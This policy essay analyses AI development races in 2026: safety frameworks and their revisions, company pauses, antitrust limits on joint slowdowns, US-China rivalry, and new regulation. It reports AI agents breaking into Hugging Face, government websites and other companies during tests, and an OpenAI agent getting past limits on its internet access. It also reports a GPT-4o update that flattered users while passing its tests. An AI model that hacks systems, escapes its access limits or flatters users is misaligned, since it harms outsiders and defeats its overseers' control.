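Most frontier developers have published a safety framework. It lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place before it goes further with a model that has them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these frameworks to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and then improves. He expected frequent revisions, and advised critics to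 watch how often companies made them and whether they settled the questions they had left open. On this view a revision is not in itself a retreat, so the reason for it matters. (Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.)

Two companies' safety frameworks have allowed for changes in response to competitors. Anthropic's October 2024 policy noted that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

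Both clauses assume that holding back achieves little once somebody else has released the same thing. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a criminal who can already use the rival's model gains little from a second one, but it is less convincing for AI that escapes its developer's control. If each of two systems has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that way, releasing the second raises the total risk from 2% to almost 4%.

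Anthropic has also dropped promises outright. In 2023 it promised to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under its third level in May 2025, and that by then it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

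The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. This is the clearest support for the first prediction, because Anthropic withdrew a written promise to stop alone when its rivals would not stop too. Yet it held back Claude Mythos only two months later, so its written policy is an imperfect guide to what it does.

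### Less time for tests, more frameworks

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had months with GPT-4, and one said that they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That may be true of faults the automated tests cover, but a model can pass tests and still have other faults. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released that month did well on its standard tests even though it flattered users.

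Safety frameworks spread over the same period. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework, to say which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and no authority can punish one that ignores them. Anthropic signed at Seoul, but its 2026 policy does not clearly fit the promise not to develop such a model.

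The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade developers on their safety practices. In December 2025, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety. Even allowing for the institute's views, these low scores are what we would expect if companies do best on the kinds of safety that customers can see.

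OpenAI's rules became stricter in at least one way after Anthropic's became looser. In September 2026, Sam Altman said that the older frameworks had dealt mostly with releasing finished models, and that the industry now needed rules for developing and testing them. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman spoke weeks after reports on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no release. That accident is a likelier cause of the stricter rules than any rival's example.

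Dario Amodei describes how recruiting could spread responsible practices between companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders cannot easily check his account. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise the practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what attracts staff. He also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals toward strong AI as well as toward better practices. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that the example works best when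 Anthropic is in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Pauses after accidents

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of several incidents in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the others:

- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, which it found by reviewing 141,000 test runs.
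- On 5 August, Meta's Muse model turned out to have broken into another company during a misconfigured security test.
- On 18 September, Google acknowledged that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.
- On 28 September, the research group Transluce reported attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, and said that they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute them.

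Webtekno reported that during training, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. It also reported that OpenAI agents entered government websites without permission.

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both stopped some of their work. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said this came at a "real competitive cost". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold so that engineers could work on security,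 according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions count against the prediction that companies will not pay for safety. OpenAI was losing money and had a strong reason to want a new product. Its run rate then did not grow for two months, which is consistent with OpenAI having given up revenue for safety, though customers may have had other reasons to go elsewhere.

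The decisions also served OpenAI's interests. An agent that exceeds its instructions might delete a customer's files or attack a customer's supplier, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is what the demand claim predicts. The training pauses mainly protected outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the governments whose sites the agents entered. But these outsiders had been able to identify the company responsible, and they could sue, prosecute or regulate it. OpenAI acted to prevent a repeat of a harm that had already happened in public under its name. Its decisions are weaker evidence of how companies would respond to a harm that has never happened, or one that nobody could trace to a single developer.

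By early November, OpenAI and Anthropic were still launching more advanced systems after calling for a slowdown, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test, because no accident forced it. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, will start in January instead of November, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would be giving up almost half its lead.

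The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic works. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what used to take it 92. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller research runs during the delay.

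Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a programmer, raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin. In its share prospectus on 26 October, the company had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to its business. The blogger takes this as evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing the products that currently earn it money, including new versions of two Claude models ten days before the share listing.

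Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is only weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Anthropic seems to have sacrificed more with Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held that model back from February to June and had probably lost a large part of a several-month lead.

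Much of the work done during the delay protects the company as well as the public. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to isolated computers, where they are harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. A stolen model could be dangerous if someone removed its safeguards, and the theft would also deprive Anthropic of its most valuable property. The alignment work is harder to explain by narrow self-interest, because it concerns a model that does not exist yet and that no customer has complained about.

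Anthropic has adopted another restriction that no customer asked for. For 14 days after it trains a model more capable than its predecessors, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

### What companies already share

Companies have cooperated on safety for years where doing so requires them to give up little. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members fund research on testing and have agreed to tell one another about threats and about flaws in their systems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, including unflattering ones.

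These arrangements resemble the exchange of accident reports among airlines. They help every member avoid mistakes that would embarrass the whole industry, and none requires a company to delay a release. A limit on the pace of development would require such delays, but no group of developers has announced a binding one.

### The calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that developers should slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The essay links to an open letter with a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei would have companies continue training models but take enough time to align and protect each one, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

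He says he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that he does not explain how he got this forecast from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards.

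Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act on their own well enough to be worth studying. He argues that another year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the danger. As in Gan's model, the benefit of delay depends on researchers using the time well.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because a company that cannot check on its rivals has no reason to trust them. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have so far received less access than Anthropic promised, partly because companies have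 trade secrets to protect.

According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), within hours Altman had agreed with the proposal, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had backed versions of it. Leaders in a stag hunt would do the same, but endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice until someone has to slow down.

By 30 November, Amodei had moved further toward legislation. In his second essay, he proposes that the law require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. To limit AI that builds its successors, he suggests that all developers be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. To slow the frontier, a law could cap the computing power that companies devote to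 capability, but Amodei prefers a rule that blocks models above a given level of capability until their safeguards have caught up.

Altman and Brockman published their own statement a few hours later. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve, and they want each developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate before it passes the next threshold. Part of their reasoning comes from the theory of races. They say shared standards are needed so that progress does not put careful companies "at a competitive disadvantage," as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. They also complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

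To say where a threshold lies, companies need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next at step i, then over N pieces

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N), where n = N.

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. Better models score lower. But developers cut text into pieces of different sizes and test on different texts, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies. According to Webtekno, he also concedes that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI calculates its published figures on its own private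 code, so nobody else can check them, and the statement has no means of enforcement.

An agreement would have to limit something the parties can observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* recalls that the 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not detect. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

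### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law might bar companies from agreeing on a slower pace, even if they trusted one another completely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason," weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se," without considering any justification. An agreement among competitors to produce less is one of these, because companies normally make it to raise prices.

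Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a joint pause looks so much like such an agreement. He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has found a remedy. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

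- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must stop, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market.
- If the companies promise one another to stop, a court may treat the promise as an illegal limit on output without considering the reason for it.

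A plaintiff trying to prove that an agreement existed would use the same promises, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause reliable.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would harm people who had no part in any sale. A company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

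Each company can lawfully slow down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but in Gan's model this achieves far less than a shared limit. Competition law therefore discourages the kind of restraint that would probably help most. A law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would remove this problem, because companies would not be conspiring by obeying it.

### The consumers' lawsuit

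In his first essay, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law to hold some of these conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly.

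Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They present Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent. They do not claim that the safety fears are false, and after the engineers' case they may not need to.

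It is hard for the plaintiffs to show that the companies agreed on anything about speed. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Several chief executives can each say that slower progress would be wise without promising one another to slow down. Lehane's remark gives the plaintiffs some further evidence, but the companies may have been working on tests or security, which need not delay any product.

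Federal officials could make the legal position clearer. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into replacing it. Several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that the agencies promise in new guidance to judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies only about lawsuits by the federal government, since it would not bind state attorneys general or stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing.

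### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Such agreements draw suspicion under competition law because companies have often cited noble reasons for keeping rivals out, and critics suspect Anthropic of doing so. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means an industry getting the government to write rules that suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that he thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed what they said.

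Il Foglio objects that when Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators and asks governments to require them of everyone, it turns its own burden into a cost for its rivals. This objection is about effects, so it would stand even if Anthropic were sincere. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that small companies could not afford to comply with such rules, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race for market share is dangerous, and for that reason does not want the company winning it to set the pace.

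According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, while the argument about AI is public. Critics gained some new evidence in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state rules. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should generally be free to set stricter rules, and that obeying the law should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

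Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its design. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, the expense would barely affect Anthropic but would consume half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million. Limiting such requirements to the most capable models would spare most start-ups. If a cap on speed applied equally to everyone, a company three months ahead would stay three months ahead. The threshold that Amodei prefers could hurt Anthropic, because a leader that reached it first would have to wait while its rivals caught up.

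## Governments as rivals, customers and regulators

An American law that made the leading developer wait at a threshold would also give Chinese developers time to catch up. Officials who worry about this treat the speed of AI development as a question of national power, so countries put pressure on one another much as companies do. But the US government also buys from American AI companies and regulates them, and its aims can differ between these roles. In 2026 it asked developers to control their models more tightly, but it also excluded one of them from defence work for refusing to drop limits on how the military could use its model.

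### The case for outpacing China

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Supporters of racing usually argue that strong AI may bring decisive military and economic power, that China would use this power to spread authoritarian rule, and that China will not slow down if the United States does. They conclude that the United States should stay ahead even at some risk. AI companies say similar things. Amodei (2026) begins *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* by saying that he believes deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries.

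The conclusion depends on how much ground the United States would lose by being careful. In an illustrative case, American officials value safe AI built first in the United States at 1, safe AI built first in China at 0.3, and a disaster at 0. At full speed, either country's project has a 20% chance of disaster, and China has a 10% chance of finishing first. Racing is then worth

0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.744.

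Suppose that slowing down halves the risk from the American project but not from the Chinese one. If China's chance of finishing first rises to q, slowing down is worth

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × 0.3 × q = 0.9 − 0.66q,

which beats racing as long as q is below about 24%. Officials with a comfortable lead should slow down even if they strongly prefer an American victory. With a lead of only a few months, the same officials might reasonably race.

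The United States uses export controls to lengthen its lead. On 16 November 2026 it announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese firms were using American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt and that China threatened countermeasures. A longer lead gives American companies more time to be cautious, but they still race one another, and each may use the extra time to get further ahead.

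### Whether China is in the same race

Some evidence supports the American fear. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has said AGI is only a step towards superintelligence.

Beijing's plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption in industry and public services. That year Chinese regulators also told companies to stop buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still let them buy. A government racing as fast as it could would be unlikely to refuse chips, though it might do so to build up its own suppliers for a longer contest. Xi Jinping has offered developing countries help with open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims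 US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That could spread Chinese influence, but it also gives away some of the advantage that a country racing in secret would protect.

China seems more interested in staying close behind the United States and profiting from AI than in putting all its resources into superintelligence. That may change. Private Chinese developers could build superintelligence without orders from Beijing, and the Chinese government would have good reason to join the race if it saw the United States pursuing a decisive advantage.

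### Taking the work away from companies

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted earlier that year that the government would take over the leading American effort by about 2028. Under another proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium, many countries would build advanced AI together in one secure facility and forbid everyone else from building it.

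A state-run project would not have to satisfy shareholders or worry about losing customers. It would also end the contest between American companies, but not the one with China. Gan's formula for the racing threshold, which is how much danger a month's delay must remove before a racing developer accepts it, gives a rough idea of the effect. If everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 8.25% with three companies to 4.25% with two state projects. But Gan assumes that the prize for leadership is half the industry's value. If each government believes that the winner takes everything, the threshold rises to 8%. The formula describes a commercial market, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how a larger prize could cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors.

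The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that states restrain themselves. The United States began it for fear of a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had none, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else carried on. Governments are also not always held accountable for the harm they do to outsiders. In December 1949 the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Lawsuits and bad publicity are less of a threat to a secret government project than to a company.

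The multinational consortium would address the race directly, but only if the United States and China both joined and could detect cheating. If they could do that, they could probably also agree to limit how fast AI is developed and leave the companies in private hands.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to hold states back in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, because the rival might use the technology to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. Each state, expecting sabotage, has reason not to make the attempt. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine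 of mutual assured destruction.

A state would carry out the threat in steps, first spying on the rival's projects and then sabotaging them covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could attack the data centres openly with cyberweapons and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance and to put large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to keep advanced chips away from terrorists, and Western countries to make more of their own chips.

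The trigger for an attack is hard to define because AI improves a little every week, whereas a missile launch is a single event. A state that waits for proof of superintelligence may wait too long. A state could also misjudge its rival, since a better training method can make an existing data centre far more dangerous without any outwardly visible change, while a huge new data centre may only be serving customers. Defenders of the theory can answer that nuclear deterrence survived for decades without both sides agreeing on every red line.

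The weaker point, in my view of the argument's structure, would be credibility.

Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and leaders who doubt that superintelligence is near will not risk war to prevent it. Sabotage also only delays development, since the victim can rebuild, spread its chips over more sites or bury them.

If the threat did work, it would limit how fast countries develop AI, which few other policies do. But it would apply only to a bid for dominance. Two countries could stay level, never provoke an attack, and still release systems that neither could control.

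### What rivals know about each other

Sabotage and restraint both depend on what each state knows about the other. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that information about a rival's capability can make a race between states either safer or more dangerous.

In the 2013 racing model, learning who is ahead can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the lead. In its two-team example, each team chooses a safety level of 0.3 when neither knows who is ahead. If they learn that the leader is ahead by only 0.05, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1. If they learn that the lead is 0.25, the leader raises it to 0.5. In this example, the effect changes from more dangerous to safer at a lead of 0.15.

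Good intelligence about rivals might therefore calm a race in which one country is far ahead. It could intensify a close race, unless the countries can use what they learn to enforce an agreement. A state that learns it is too far behind to catch up may also turn to sabotage, which the racing model leaves out.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It accepted most military uses but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

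In his statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. He said that officials had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He called these threats contradictory, because officials would be treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

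Anthropic refused to give way. The next day, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formalised the decision on 3 March. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that his department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the vast majority of customers were unaffected, because the designation covered only direct use of Claude in the department's contracts.

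Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed:

- In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. The law before it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the court held that openly enforcing a contract was neither. Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it.
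- In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government by two votes to one. The law before it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute and not because of Anthropic's public statements.

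The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced restrictions it disliked. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ban remains in force for now. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

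### What the dispute says about demand

If alignment means doing what the institution an AI serves wants, the department was asking for a more aligned product. Anthropic's two limits protected Americans whom the government might watch and anyone an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. Critch expected customers to ignore such outsiders.

The government also has a reasonable point. Commanders cannot easily plan around software whose maker decides which missions it will support, and voters cannot remove Anthropic's board as they can a government. Whether a company or an elected government should set these limits is a political question that the market cannot settle.

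An ordinary customer who dislikes a safeguard can only shop elsewhere, but the department could also tell its contractors to stop using the product, and some may drop Anthropic entirely as a precaution. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

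Still, Anthropic kept its limits and prospered. By the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in about $185 million a day, nearly the value of the whole contract. A company that depended on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse.

Governments can also use their position to ask for more safety. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine early versions of their models before release. A buyer can consistently want thorough tests of a product and resist limits on its use, because it learns from the tests what it is getting, while the limits protect others.

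### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways
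2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to have problems fixed
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The Accord sets no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Gan notes that companies need not publish their audit results. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the Accord says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

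These promises could improve safety at a company without such controls, but they would have added less at OpenAI, which already had a board-level safety committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The audits could help more, but each company chooses its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for their ratings.

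The American government has little capacity to check the audits itself. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* reports that its main testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so the centre's budget would come to about $250,000 per model if spread evenly.

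### State and European law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so the law's effect probably depends more on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment than on the fines. The legislature's original bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

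An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers. If a developer only publishes its policies, outsiders have to take its word for what it does. An auditor with enough access can compare the developer's account with its records, which makes it harder for the developer to publish a policy and then ignore it.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2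 billion.

| Measure | Safety effort | Disclosure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Controls and audits, but voluntary | Within the company and to its auditor | No limit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Indirectly, through publicity | To the public and the state | No limit |
| Illinois audit law | Through audits | To auditors | No limit |
| EU AI Act | Legal duties to assess and reduce risk | To the Commission | Can hold up a particular model in Europe |

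None of these measures sets a common pace, though the EU can delay a sale. A developer that expects the Commission to block an unsafe model has a reason to finish its safety work before selling the model there, but it can keep training the model and using it internally outside the EU. Writing the Accord's four steps into law would make them binding but, as Gan points out, would still let each company choose its own speed. The legislation Amodei has proposed would go further.

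Governments could also slow a race by making winning less valuable. In Gan's model, if the prize for leadership falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, racing developers cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the prize rises to three quarters, they put 95% into capability research. A steep tax on the largest profits would shrink the prize, as would splitting government contracts among several developers. A single huge contract for the best model would enlarge it.

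### Who can afford the rules

Critics of Amodei's proposals objected that fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and that objection applies to these laws too. New York avoids much of the problem with a revenue threshold that exempts start-ups altogether. A state institute can also test models at public expense, as Britain's does, so that small developers need not buy the same tests. Training a frontier model already requires so much spending on chips that the cost of preparing reports is unlikely to decide whether a developer enters the market.

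Exemptions are also risky, because a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model or publish one for anyone to download. A threshold based on a model's capability would cover such a model, but somebody would have to test it first. The objection applies more strongly to the Accord's plan for standards. Six large companies will write the standards together, and if lawmakers later adopt them, smaller rivals will have to follow rules that their competitors designed.

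### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Rules in one country do not reassure developers who fear competition from another. On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China confirmed both the next day. Their statements match closely, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to "AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

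Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick and credible warning through the channel would give Chinese officials a reason to wait before responding.

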